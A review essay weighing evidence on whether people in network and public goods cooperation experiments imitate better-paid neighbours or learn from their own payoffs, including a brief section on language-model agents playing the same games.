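Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, had 400 biology students play the prisoner's dilemma in 25 groups of 16. Each group filled a 4 × 4 lattice with periodic boundaries and played 25 rounds. In each round, a player made one choice that applied to all four neighbours. In each pairing, two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors earned €0.10 each. If only one defected, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator nothing. After every round, players saw what each neighbour had done and earned, which is enough information to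 apply the Fermi rule.

In 15 of the groups, players kept the same neighbours throughout. In the other 10, the program moved everyone to a new place after each round, so that lasting clusters of cooperators could not form. Cooperation held up no better with fixed neighbours, although it should have if network reciprocity works among people. In both treatments, about 70% of players cooperated in the first round, and cooperation then declined. The treatments differed significantly only in round 4, and not after a correction for the number of rounds compared.

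Clusters have little room to form among sixteen players, so Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 students on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, defecting against a cooperator paid 10 cents, and everything else paid nothing, which makes the game a weak prisoner's dilemma with b ≈ 1.43. The same students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with reshuffled neighbours, and 58 with fixed neighbours in new positions.

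In the first part, more than half of the players cooperated at the start, and the share fell to about 20% within some 25 rounds. It stayed near 20% when neighbours were reshuffled. When players got fixed neighbours again, 32% cooperated at first, so some hoped to start afresh, but the share soon fell back to about the same level. Grujić and colleagues also simulated players who copy their best-paid neighbour, using the same lattice and payoffs. Those populations ended up with either no cooperators or almost all cooperators, never the 20% seen in the experiment.

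### Fitting the Fermi rule to choices

To fit an update rule, researchers look for the parameter values that bring its predictions closest to the recorded choices. The ordinary Fermi rule is hard to fit because it assumes each player compares payoffs with one random neighbour, and researchers can't tell which neighbour a real person compared with. Traulsen and colleagues instead compared each player with the best-paid neighbour who had played the other strategy.

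The groups with fixed neighbours made 5,760 decisions after the first round. In 4,315 of them, at least one neighbour had played the other strategy. For these decisions, Traulsen and colleagues calculated how much more or less than the player the best-paid of those neighbours had earned, and how often players switched at each payoff gap. They then fitted the Fermi curve to these frequencies by adjusting β.

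The best fit was β = 1.20 ± 0.25, apparently with payoffs in euros. With this value, a player copies a neighbour who earned €0.40 more with probability 0.62, and one who earned €0.40 less with probability 0.38. For comparison with the simulations, rescaling the payoffs so that mutual defection pays 0 and mutual cooperation pays 1 gives a noise K of about 4.2, whereas most simulations use values between 0.1 and 0.5. People's choices followed payoffs, but much more loosely than those of simulated players.

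In the other 1,445 decisions, all four neighbours had done the same as the player. A Fermi imitator never switches in this situation, but people switched about a quarter of the time. Defectors surrounded by defectors started cooperating in 25% of 1,400 cases, and cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected in 28% of 45 cases. In Takesue's simulations, random changes by a tenth of the players each round destroyed most of the imitators' cooperation, so clusters of cooperators were unlikely to last among these students.

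Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the same data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and simulated a Fermi rule with the noise and spontaneous switching they had measured. Cooperation in the simulations was the same with fixed and reshuffled neighbours, even on a 100 × 100 lattice. So the lack of a network effect in the reshuffling experiments rules out accurate imitation, but people could still be imitating with many errors.

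When Traulsen and colleagues fitted cooperators and defectors separately, the curves gave cooperators a 0.53 chance of switching strategy at equal payoffs and defectors a 0.31 chance. If people compared only payoffs, the two chances would be the same, so the fit gives reason to doubt that people simply copy better-paid neighbours.

The upward slope of the curve is also ambiguous, because the payoff gap includes the player's own payoff. A cooperator surrounded by defectors earns nothing and so faces a large gap. If this player ignores all earnings and simply stops cooperating when the neighbours don't cooperate, the player will still switch most often when the gap is large, and the data will look like Fermi imitation.

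### Why a 75% match is weak evidence

A cruder test is to count how often players did what their best-paid neighbour had done in the previous round. In the 2012 analysis, Grujić and colleagues found that about 75% of choices matched. Many of these matches could have occurred without copying, because the best-paid neighbour was nearly always a defector and most choices were defections.

If someone defects at random 75% of the time, ignoring others, and the best-paid neighbour is a defector 95% of the time, their choices will match in 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5% of rounds. In the experiment, the rate of matching rose over the game along with the share of defectors, as it would if matching mostly reflected how common defection was.

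To measure how much of the match was coincidence, Grujić and colleagues kept each player's sequence of choices but randomly rearranged who sat next to whom 10,000 times, counting the matches each time. The real match was slightly higher than the rearranged ones, by a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.001 with fixed neighbours and 0.028 with reshuffled ones). In the 13 × 13 experiment, the match was above 70%, but the same kind of test showed no more imitation than chance would produce. None of those players said in the questionnaire afterwards that they had copied their best-paid neighbour.

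Even a real excess of matches would not show that people respond to payoffs, since they might be responding to their neighbours' choices. These explanations can be distinguished because a neighbour's payoff also depends on players farther away, so two people can see the same choices around them but different earnings. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, summarise a later reanalysis of several experiments, which found that people did not base their decisions on others' payoffs, even when they could see them, and that they cooperated more when their partners had cooperated more.

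An experiment could test more directly whether people copy better-paid neighbours. Zhou and colleagues suggest varying the information available to players, or recording which information they ask for during the game. A player who never looks up a neighbour's earnings cannot be following the Fermi rule.

### Moody conditional cooperation

Conditional cooperators cooperate more when others do. In the 13 × 13 experiment, Grujić and colleagues found that people behaved this way only if they had just cooperated themselves, a pattern they called "moody" conditional cooperation. In the final part of the experiment, players who had cooperated in the last round did so again more than half the time if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Players who had defected seldom cooperated, and did so slightly less often the more of their neighbours had cooperated.

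The 2012 analysis found the same pattern among Traulsen's students. In its straight-line fits, a student's probability of cooperating is 0.20 + 0.35y after cooperating and 0.22 − 0.08y after defecting, where y is the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round. The published formula multiplies the slopes by the number of cooperating neighbours, but that would give a probability of 1.6 after cooperating when all four neighbours cooperated, so the slopes must refer to the share.

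| Cooperating neighbours out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cooperating after having cooperated | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Chance of cooperating after having defected | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The value of 0.55 is uncertain. Players who had cooperated rarely had four cooperating neighbours, and in the 45 such cases with fixed neighbours, they cooperated again 72% of the time.

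The lines also explain why the lattice mattered so little. In a well-mixed population of such players, y equals the share of cooperators x, which settles where

x = x(0.20 + 0.35x) + (1 − x)(0.22 − 0.08x)

The solution is a cooperation share of x ≈ 0.22, close to the level in the larger experiment. A network can change this share only by making cooperators more likely to be neighbours. If pairs of neighbours both cooperated 50% more often than chance would predict, the share would rise only from 22% to 23%.

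However, an average rule hides large differences between people. Grujić and colleagues sorted the players in the 13 × 13 experiment by how they behaved in each part.

| Type of player | First part, fixed | Second part, reshuffled | Third part, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always or mostly cooperates | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Conditional cooperator | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Mostly defects | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| Always defects | 15 | 38 | 33 |

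By the third part, nearly half of the players hardly reacted to their neighbours. A simulation in which everyone followed the average moody rule got the level of cooperation about right, but the simulated players' earnings were too similar. A simulation with the observed mixture of types reproduced both the level of cooperation and the spread of earnings. The types earned about the same in the third part, so a player who copied high earners would have had little reason to change type.

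The two experiments give conflicting evidence about why people behave this way. When neighbours were reshuffled in the 13 × 13 experiment, the pattern changed, and players who had cooperated were less likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues concluded that moody cooperation is a form of direct reciprocity, which has no point if the neighbours are about to be replaced. But Traulsen's students showed the same moody pattern with fixed and reshuffled neighbours, although those with reshuffled neighbours could not reciprocate with anyone in particular. The order of play might explain the difference. The 169 students in the 13 × 13 experiment reached the reshuffled part after 47 rounds of disappointing attempts to cooperate, whereas Traulsen's reshuffled groups were new to the game.

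### Experiments on larger networks

In models of imitation, cooperation also depends on the kind of network. Where a few players have many links, those players earn a lot and others copy them, so cooperation can spread from a well-connected cooperator. In simulations by Cimini and Sánchez, accurate Fermi imitators playing a weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5 cooperated more than half the time on scale-free networks.

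Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested this in 2012 with 1,229 people and the same payoffs of 7, 10 and 0. Of these, 625 played on a lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 played on a heterogeneous network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) gives the average share of rounds in which people cooperated.

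| Network | Fixed neighbours | Reshuffled neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| Heterogeneous | 40.5% | 32.2% |

People on the heterogeneous network cooperated 3.7 percentage points more often than those on the lattice. But the gap was still 3.0 points when neighbours changed every round, which suggests that stable groups forming around well-connected players explained little of it.

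People cooperated about 8 points more with fixed neighbours than with reshuffled ones. Fixed links may have a modest benefit, but as in the 13 × 13 experiment, the same people played both versions, one after the other. People who have already seen cooperation collapse tend to start the next game cooperating less, so the order of play could explain some of the difference. Traulsen's experiment avoided this problem by using separate groups, and the difference there was not significant.

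Smaller experiments with other network shapes gave similar results. In their 2012 analysis, Grujić and colleagues mention that Cassar found cooperation hard to reach on several small networks, and that Suri and Watts found no significant effect of network shape in an online experiment.

Cimini and Sánchez argue that the missing network effect is evidence of how people choose. They simulated seven update rules on artificial and real networks, including the email contacts of a university and a network of 10,679 users of an encryption program. The network affected cooperation only under rules that compare payoffs with neighbours. It had no effect when players copied a random neighbour regardless of payoff or learned from their own payoffs, much as theory predicts for players who evaluate only their own payoffs. According to *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on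 networks* (2014), reinforcement learning was the only rule that reproduced all the experimental results. The argument is weaker against the Fermi rule, since Cimini and Sánchez also found that very noisy Fermi imitators stay near their initial level of cooperation. The reanalysis of payoffs is therefore the stronger evidence against imitation.

### When a fixed network helped

The clearest case of a fixed network sustaining cooperation among people comes from an experiment that David Rand, Martin Nowak and colleagues published in 2014. They varied the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c and the number of neighbours k. Cooperation stayed high when

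b/c > k

and declined when the ratio was lower or when they reshuffled the players. This is the same condition that weak-selection theory gives for players who choose which neighbour to copy by payoff and ignore their own.

Subtracting €0.10 from every payoff in Traulsen's experiment turns the game into a donation game with a benefit of €0.30 and a cost of €0.10. The benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 is below the number of neighbours each player had, which was four, so the theory predicts that the lattice will not increase cooperation.

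For other payoffs, the same theory requires

(k + 1)R + (k − 1)S > (k − 1)T + (k + 1)P

| Experiment | k | Left side | Right side | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues, payoffs in cents | 4 | 150 | 170 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues, 13 × 13 lattice | 8 | 63 | 70 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 4 | 35 | 30 | Yes |

The condition therefore explains the first two null results better than the third. In theory, most players on that lattice should cooperate, but people cooperated in 37% of rounds. The weak prisoner's dilemma may be a poor test, because its cost of cooperating depends on what the neighbour does and the theory predicts only a tendency among players who barely respond to payoffs.

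The success of b/c > k does not show that people imitate better-paid neighbours, because reciprocity should also work best when k is small and b/c is large. With two neighbours, a player who stops cooperating takes away half of each neighbour's possible gains and is much easier to identify than one defector among eight. A higher benefit makes it more worthwhile to keep such a relationship going. Reshuffling neighbours destroys reciprocity as well as clusters, so it cannot separate the two explanations. An experimenter could separate them by hiding the neighbours' payoffs while still showing their choices, which should prevent imitation by payoff but not reciprocity.

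### People in the snowdrift game

There is less evidence from the snowdrift game. *Human cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues, 2007) compared it with the prisoner's dilemma, using 96 students who played 12 rounds in fixed pairs.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 300 | −100 | 400 | 0 | 29% |
| Snowdrift game | 200 | 100 | 300 | 0 | 48% |

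People cooperated more in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma, and the snowdrift result was close to the 50% that theory predicts for a large population of imitators. But the payoffs correspond to b = 300 and c = 200, which gives r = 0.5, and at this value aspiration learners and people who toss a coin also cooperate half the time. The result is therefore almost no evidence of which rule the students used.

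Kümmerli and colleagues classified the players' strategies by how often each player cooperated after defecting against a cooperator. They counted 19 players as using something like tit-for-tat, which usually cooperates then, and 32 as using win-stay, lose-shift, which does not. The other 45 fitted neither. Moody conditional cooperators also rarely cooperate then, so some of the 32 may have been using that strategy instead. The payment scheme might matter too, because only the four highest earners in each game won cash.

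*If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly* (Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2013) provides a better test because it varied the cost ratio r. Students played in groups of five, and in the sessions without punishment, cooperation fell as r rose. At r = 0.2, the most common group had three cooperators, though a share of 1 − r would mean four. At r = 0.8, the most common group had one cooperator, which matches 1 − r, and about a fifth of the groups had none. The result at low r is closer to what self-evaluators would produce, since their share of cooperators lies between one half and 1 − r, while the result at high r is what imitators would produce. The groups were too small for either comparison to be decisive.

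The players did respond to incentives, though. A quarter of them defected in every round at the highest cost ratio, and none did at the lowest. Neither study placed people on a network, so neither tested Hauert and Doebeli's prediction that a lattice often lowers cooperation in the snowdrift game.

### Language-model agents on networks

Network structure did affect cooperation in *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025), which replaced people with 50 language-model agents, each prompted to act out one of 16 personality types. On a network where every agent had four neighbours, both sides cooperated on 48% of links in the prisoner's dilemma and 57% in the snowdrift game. After random rewiring with probability one half, the figures were 37% and 44%. Qiu suggests that shortcuts expose clusters of cooperators to distant defectors, but the regular network was the least clustered of all by Qiu's own measurements,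 so something else must explain its advantage. The agents also chose separately for each neighbour, unlike people in the lattice experiments, and they knew how cooperative their neighbourhood had been. Without that information, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma dropped to between 23% and 25% on every network. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues gave their agents the same rules as the 1,229 people, including a single choice for all neighbours, and selected the model whose average cooperation was closest to the human level. Its agents cooperated 29% of the time on the lattice and 31% on the heterogeneous network, so the network hardly mattered for them either. But on the lattice, their response to cooperative neighbours after defecting had the opposite slope to the human one.

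## Whether aspiration learning reproduces human play

If people don't copy better-paid neighbours, the main candidate for explaining the moody pattern that experimenters keep finding is learning from one's own payoffs. Some researchers have simulated such learners and compared them with the experiments, and others have fitted learning rules to people's recorded choices.

### Learning how moody to be

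In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez simulated 1,000 players who follow a moody rule. A player cooperates with probability w after defecting and u + vy after cooperating, where y is the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round. Players start with random values of u, v and w and can revise them after every round of a prisoner's dilemma (T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.5) played with about ten neighbours.

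Cimini and Sánchez tried seven ways of revising the numbers. In five of them, a player copies all three numbers from a neighbour. The other two are best response, which shifts the numbers towards whatever would have given a higher payoff in the last round, and Bush–Mosteller learning.

| How players revise | Long-run cooperation | What happens to u, v and w |
|---|---|---|
| Copying by payoff, including the Fermi rule | Depends on the network, often none | Usually one set survives, a different one in each run |
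| Copying a random neighbour | Near the starting level | One random set survives |
| Best response | None | u and w fall to 0 |
| Bush–Mosteller learning with A = 0.5 | About 30% on every network | They settle around the same values in every run |

Accurate Fermi imitators ended up defecting. Only Bush–Mosteller learning gave a level of cooperation like that in the experiments, values of u, v and w compatible with those fitted to people's choices, and no effect of the network.

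Cimini and Sánchez attribute the last result to learners not looking at each other. Learners do revise their parameters without looking at their neighbours, but the moody rule still responds to neighbours. This response is too weak to matter much. In the calculation with the moody rule fitted to Traulsen's students, even strong clustering raised cooperation only from 22% to 23%. Copying is much more effective at making neighbours alike.

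The outcome did depend on the aspiration level, A. When A was between R and T, so that even mutual cooperation left players dissatisfied, about half of them cooperated. When A was below P, cooperation died out in the well-mixed population and survived only on fixed networks, which contradicts the experiments. When aspirations started between P and R and adapted to experience, they stayed in that range on average, and about 20% of players cooperated.

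Overall cooperation fell to 25% when a fifth of the population always defected and to 20% when two fifths did. The learners therefore still cooperated 31% and 33% of the time, so the defectors hardly changed the learners' behavior.

Ezaki and colleagues object that Cimini and Sánchez built the moody pattern into their model. After each round in which a player used the moody rule for cooperators, u and v move by the same fraction of their distance to 0 or 1, so the gap between them shrinks until they are equal. The chance of cooperating again is then u(1 + y), which rises with y whenever u is above zero. This chance doubles between no cooperating neighbours and all of them, whereas the line fitted to Traulsen's students nearly triples, from 0.20 to 0.55. The simulation is therefore good evidence that learning can sustain cooperation among moody players, but weak evidence about why people are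 moody.

### Moody behaviour without watching the neighbours

Ezaki and colleagues used simpler players, ordinary Bush–Mosteller learners with a fixed aspiration level A and access only to their own last action and payoff. One hundred of these learners played 25 rounds on a 10 × 10 lattice, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each began with a probability of cooperating of p = 0.5 and took the opposite of its intended action 20% of the time.

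Players could not see their neighbours' choices, but the results still looked like moody conditional cooperation because those choices affected the players' payoffs. Averaged over four neighbours, a cooperator earns 3y and a defector earns 1 + 4y. Suppose A = 0.5, the sensitivity h is 0.4 and a player has p = 0.2 before the round.

| Share of neighbours who cooperated, y | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
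|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if the player cooperated | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Chance of cooperating next | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Payoff if the player defected | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of cooperating next | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The chances include the 20% error rate. A cooperator is disappointed if nobody else cooperates and increasingly satisfied as more neighbours do, so their chance of cooperating again rises with y. A defector earns at least 1, which is always above A, so defection is always reinforced, and more strongly when more neighbours cooperate. But p is already low and has little room to fall, so the line is nearly flat. The fitted lines for Traulsen's students have almost the same slopes.

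In a whole population, players who have just cooperated also tend to have a higher p than those who have just defected. This raises the line for cooperators above the line for defectors even when no neighbour cooperated.

The mechanism works only for some aspiration levels:

- When A is between 0 and 1 (between S and P) and h is above about 0.25, the simulated players resemble people.
- When A is well below 0, every outcome is satisfactory. Players reinforce whatever they did, and their choices hardly depend on their neighbours.
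- When A is above 1, mutual defection disappoints. At A = 2, the player in the example would cooperate with probability 0.50 after defecting among defectors and only 0.24 after cooperating among them. People show no such gap.

The pattern also appeared on random networks, in well-mixed groups of five, and when up to half of the players always defected. Ezaki and colleagues also found it in a public goods game with groups of four and a multiplier of 1.6, where a player treats any contribution above a threshold as cooperation. The pattern was robust when h was above about 0.2, A was at most 1 (the payoff when nobody contributes), and the threshold was between 10% and 40% of what the player could give.

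The error rate probably helps set the level of cooperation. With 20% errors, cooperation cannot fall below 20%, which is roughly where it settled in the 13 × 13 experiment. Ezaki and colleagues report that their results changed little when they varied the error rate and the number of rounds.

The two simulation studies point to different aspiration levels in people. Cimini and Sánchez's learners match the experiments when A lies between P and R, and Ezaki and colleagues' learners when it lies between S and P. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that low aspirations protect people from free-riders. A player who is dissatisfied with mutual defection keeps trying to cooperate, and a partner who always defects can exploit every attempt. But pairs of learners with aspirations this low can get stuck in joint defection.

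### Reproducing a pattern and identifying a rule

A player who responds to what the neighbours do and a player who looks only at the payoff can produce the same moody pattern. The lattice experiments cannot distinguish them, because once a player has chosen an action, the payoff depends only on how many neighbours cooperated. In the example, a cooperator earns 1.5 exactly when two neighbours cooperate. An experimenter could tell these players apart by adding random bonuses to payoffs, or by showing players only their payoffs or only their neighbours' actions.

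Another approach is to test which rule best predicts each person's next choice. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, did this with 200 students at Hokkaido University. The students played in groups of four, 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and 20 of a public goods game. Half kept the same partners and half got new ones every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player received 25 yen per round and could give up 15 of them to give each of the other three 10. After every round, the students saw what everyone in their current group had done and earned.

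The students were moody in a different way from earlier participants. In fixed groups, they cooperated more when the others had cooperated, even if they themselves had just defected. They were also more likely to cooperate if they had cooperated in the previous round, by about the same amount whatever the others did. With changing partners, they responded to the others' choices in the public goods game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

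Horita and colleagues compared four models: conditional cooperation, its moody version, the Bush–Mosteller model that Ezaki and colleagues used, and the Roth–Erev model. The Roth–Erev model keeps a running score for each action, based on its past payoffs, and favours the action with the higher score. The table shows how far each model's Akaike information criterion is above the lowest in its column. The criterion measures how badly a model fits, with a penalty for extra parameters.

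| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, fixed partners | Prisoner's dilemma, changing partners | Public goods game, fixed partners | Public goods game, changing partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | 524 | 757 | 601 | 979 |
| Moody conditional cooperation | 138 | 347 | 0 | 62 |
| Bush–Mosteller | 3 | 0 | 105 | 4 |
| Roth–Erev | 0 | 89 | 30 | 0 |

The learning models did best in three of the four columns, but differences in the criterion can look large with 1,900 choices to predict. In the prisoner's dilemma with fixed partners, the likelihoods imply that the Bush–Mosteller model typically gave a probability of 0.61 to the choice a student made, against 0.59 for the moody model and 0.53 for plain conditional cooperation. A coin toss would give 0.50. Horita and colleagues describe the learning models as roughly as accurate as the moody one.

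The fit also undermines the idea of aspiration. The best-fitting A was below 10 yen, the lowest payoff anyone could get, so according to the model no student was ever dissatisfied. Ezaki and colleagues had found that the moody pattern mostly disappears when A is that low. The fitted model is therefore mainly a model of habit, in which people repeat what they did before, more firmly when it paid well.

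The learning models may fit better partly because they can track lasting differences in people's habits, which were large in the 13 × 13 experiment. All the students in a treatment shared the same parameters, but a learner's p depends on that player's whole history. If a student defects every round, their p soon falls and the model predicts more defection. The moody model uses only the previous round, so it cannot distinguish a committed defector from a cooperator who defected once. A fairer comparison would give each student their own parameters in every model, though 20 rounds per student is little data for that. Cimini and Sánchez also considered the earlier data too noisy to estimate parameters for individual participants.

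### Learners or disappointed cooperators

Economists have disputed the same question for longer in public goods games where the multiplier m is below the group size N, so that contributing nothing pays best. People still typically start by contributing about half of their money, then contribute less each round. One explanation is that most people are willing to cooperate if others do, and give up when they meet free-riders. The other is that many people don't understand the game at first and learn from their payoffs that contributing costs them money.

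Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, found a way to separate the accounts. If people learn from their payoffs, they should learn faster when their payoffs depend more on their own choices. With a = m/N as the return on each unit contributed, the share of the payoff range that a player controls is

|1 − a| / (|1 − a| + a(N − 1))

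Burton-Chellew and West first checked that people can learn in this way. They had 216 participants put virtual coins into a "black box" and see what came out. The participants did not know the output depended on other players, so they could not be reacting to anyone's unfairness.

| Group size N | Return on each unit, a | Share under own control | Contributions after 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
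| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | 15% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | just over 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | just over 50% |

They then collected 237 ordinary public goods games with 17,940 participants. Contributions started at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. They fell faster where players had more control over their payoffs, and models based on fairness or concern for the group explained the differences less well. In ten further games where contributing fully was best for everyone, including the contributor, contributions started at about 66% and rose faster when players had more control. Altruists who understood the game would have contributed everything from the start.

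There is also some evidence of imitation in these games. Contributions fell faster when players could see what their groupmates earned, and players' control over their own payoffs then mattered less. Lower contributors always earn more than others in the same group, so seeing everyone's earnings makes free-riding look attractive. People may use others' earnings in small groups, where the comparison is obvious, even though the reanalysis of network experiments found no sign that they did so there.

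Group averages can show that learning fits the speed of the decline in cooperation, but they can't show which learning rule people follow. An aspiration level plays no part in the argument. In *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015) had earlier found that a rule aimed at raising personal income best explained individual behaviour. One such rule is directional learning, in which players keep moving their contribution in whichever direction last paid off. Horita and colleagues fitted this rule to their own public goods data, and it did worse than all four of their models. They attributed the disagreement mostly to differences in statistical method.

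Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, ran a kind of experiment missing from the network studies. They put 616 people in groups of four and assigned them to see, after each round, only their own payoff, only the others' contributions, both, or neither.

| Information after each round | Groups | Result over nine rounds |
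|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 40 | Fell from 49% to 18%, or 3.6 points a round |
| Others' contributions only | 53 | Fell from 47% to 29%, or 1.9 points a round |
| Both | 40 | Fell about as fast as with own payoff only |
| Neither | 21 | Fell, but more slowly than in the other three |

Players who know the others' contributions can work out their own payoff, so showing it to them should make no difference if they understand the game. But it made contributions fall 1.5 points a round faster, which is the best direct evidence that payoffs drive much of the decline. The claim that information about others has a negligible effect is less certain. Compared with no information, it made contributions fall an estimated 0.9 points a round faster, and the confidence interval reaches 2.2 points. The comparison included only 21 groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

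In the same study, 82% of the participants contributed money when their groupmates were computers, and only 25% knew that the most profitable choice doesn't depend on what others contribute. Conditional cooperation may therefore result partly from misunderstanding the rules. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* likewise found that people learned from their payoffs when their groupmates were computers playing at random.

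A 2024 article by Guangrong Wang and colleagues, *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, challenged this view. Participants had to answer every quiz question about the incentives correctly before playing, and by the researchers' own measure only 2.5% to 4% then misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, answered that 74% of participants in one of the two experiments failed the comprehension question from the earlier research, even after passing the quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, pointed out that the study had no comparison group with the usual, shorter instructions, so it could not show that better instruction had reduced confusion. Wang and colleagues replied to both,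 arguing in the titles of *Reply to Strømland et al* and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* that experimenters should minimise confusion and not use it to explain cooperation.

That advice is sensible for experiments on what people value, but it does not remove the evidence from existing experiments that people learn from payoffs. A comprehension test can't settle the matter alone, because someone may know that free-riding earns more and still need a few rounds to act on it, and someone who fails the test may also be moved by fairness. The two accounts are compatible, and it is still unclear how much each contributes. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, narrowed the question by arguing that changes in beliefs about other players cannot by themselves explain the decline.

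### A trained agent among simulated learners

Whether people imitate others or learn from payoffs matters for raising cooperation, because imitators need a good example and payoff learners need cooperation to be rewarding. Kulkarni and Brunswicker tried setting an example in a simulation with no human participants. They put one agent, trained by deep reinforcement learning, into a public goods game with three Bush–Mosteller learners. The game had a multiplier of 1.6 and lasted 25 rounds, and the learners had A = 1 and h = 0.4.

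One version of the agent received a reward for the learners' total contributions, and another for the number of contributions above half. Over 10,000 games each, total contributions were 8.22% and 8.85% higher than in games with four learners. The difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. Both learned to contribute heavily for about seven rounds and then cut back. The learners' contributions began to rise around round 10 and stayed up without further help.

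The totals rose from 37.0 to about 40. If they cover three learners over 25 rounds, the maximum is 75, so the average contribution rose from about 49% to about 53% or 54%. Kulkarni and Brunswicker attribute the gain to a social norm that the agent establishes early. But the learners see only their payoffs, not anyone's contribution, so they cannot follow a norm. Each unit the agent contributes adds 0.4 to each learner's payoff.

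Learners who contribute more than the threshold of 0.4 are satisfied if the three others together contribute more than one and a half times as much as they do. A learner who gives 0.5 needs the others to give more than 0.75 in total. An agent that gives 1 guarantees this alone, so in the first rounds learners are nearly always satisfied when they contribute, and their contributions grow. The agent's contribution also satisfies learners who contribute little, which may be why the gain is modest.

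Two things limit how far the result applies to people. The learners all followed the same rule, whereas real groups include free-riders, as Kulkarni and Brunswicker acknowledge. If the simulation used the learning formula as printed, with its swapped defection cases, satisfied low contributors would also cut their contributions too sharply. With an expected contribution of 0.3 and a stimulus of 0.2, the next value would be 0.16 instead of 0.24. This would exaggerate the downward spirals that the agent rescues the learners from.

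### Evidence from group loans

Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed real-world cooperation for up to five years among 7,108 borrowers in 1,589 groups in Sierra Leone. Each group, usually of five people, is jointly responsible for repaying a loan in monthly instalments. If the group fails to repay in full, none of its members can borrow again, so each is tempted to pay less than a fair share and let the others make up the difference.

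Repayment fell over each loan and jumped when the next one began, after staff reminded the members of their obligations. Among groups that continued, the share of each instalment that arrived within 30 days fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month and rose by 4.24 points at a restart. The fall became steeper with each new loan. In 73 interviews, borrowers and staff described members as becoming relaxed, lethargic or tired of paying. Sabin and colleagues conclude that motivation wears out. They argue against learning as the main cause, because people who had learned that paying was a bad idea would not be expected to start again with the same partners and rules.

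This is a strong objection to the confused-learner account for these borrowers, who had known the rules for years. It is weaker against Bush–Mosteller learning, which relies on habit rather than knowledge of the rules. Every instalment costs a borrower money, while the reward comes all at once with the next loan. A learner who judged each month by its payoff could gradually stop paying and start again when the new loan arrived. In the 13 × 13 experiment, though, a restart without any such reward also raised cooperation, from about 20% to 32%. A learner who carried p over from the previous part would not have shown this jump. To produce it, learners would have to reset p at each restart, as Tanabe and Masuda's players do with each new opponent.

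Group lending also resembles the snowdrift game more than the prisoner's dilemma. The group loses everything if it falls short, so paying is the best choice for a member whose money makes the difference. The lender records what each group pays but not who paid it, so the repayment data cannot show whether a member stopped paying after a disappointing month or after seeing others default.
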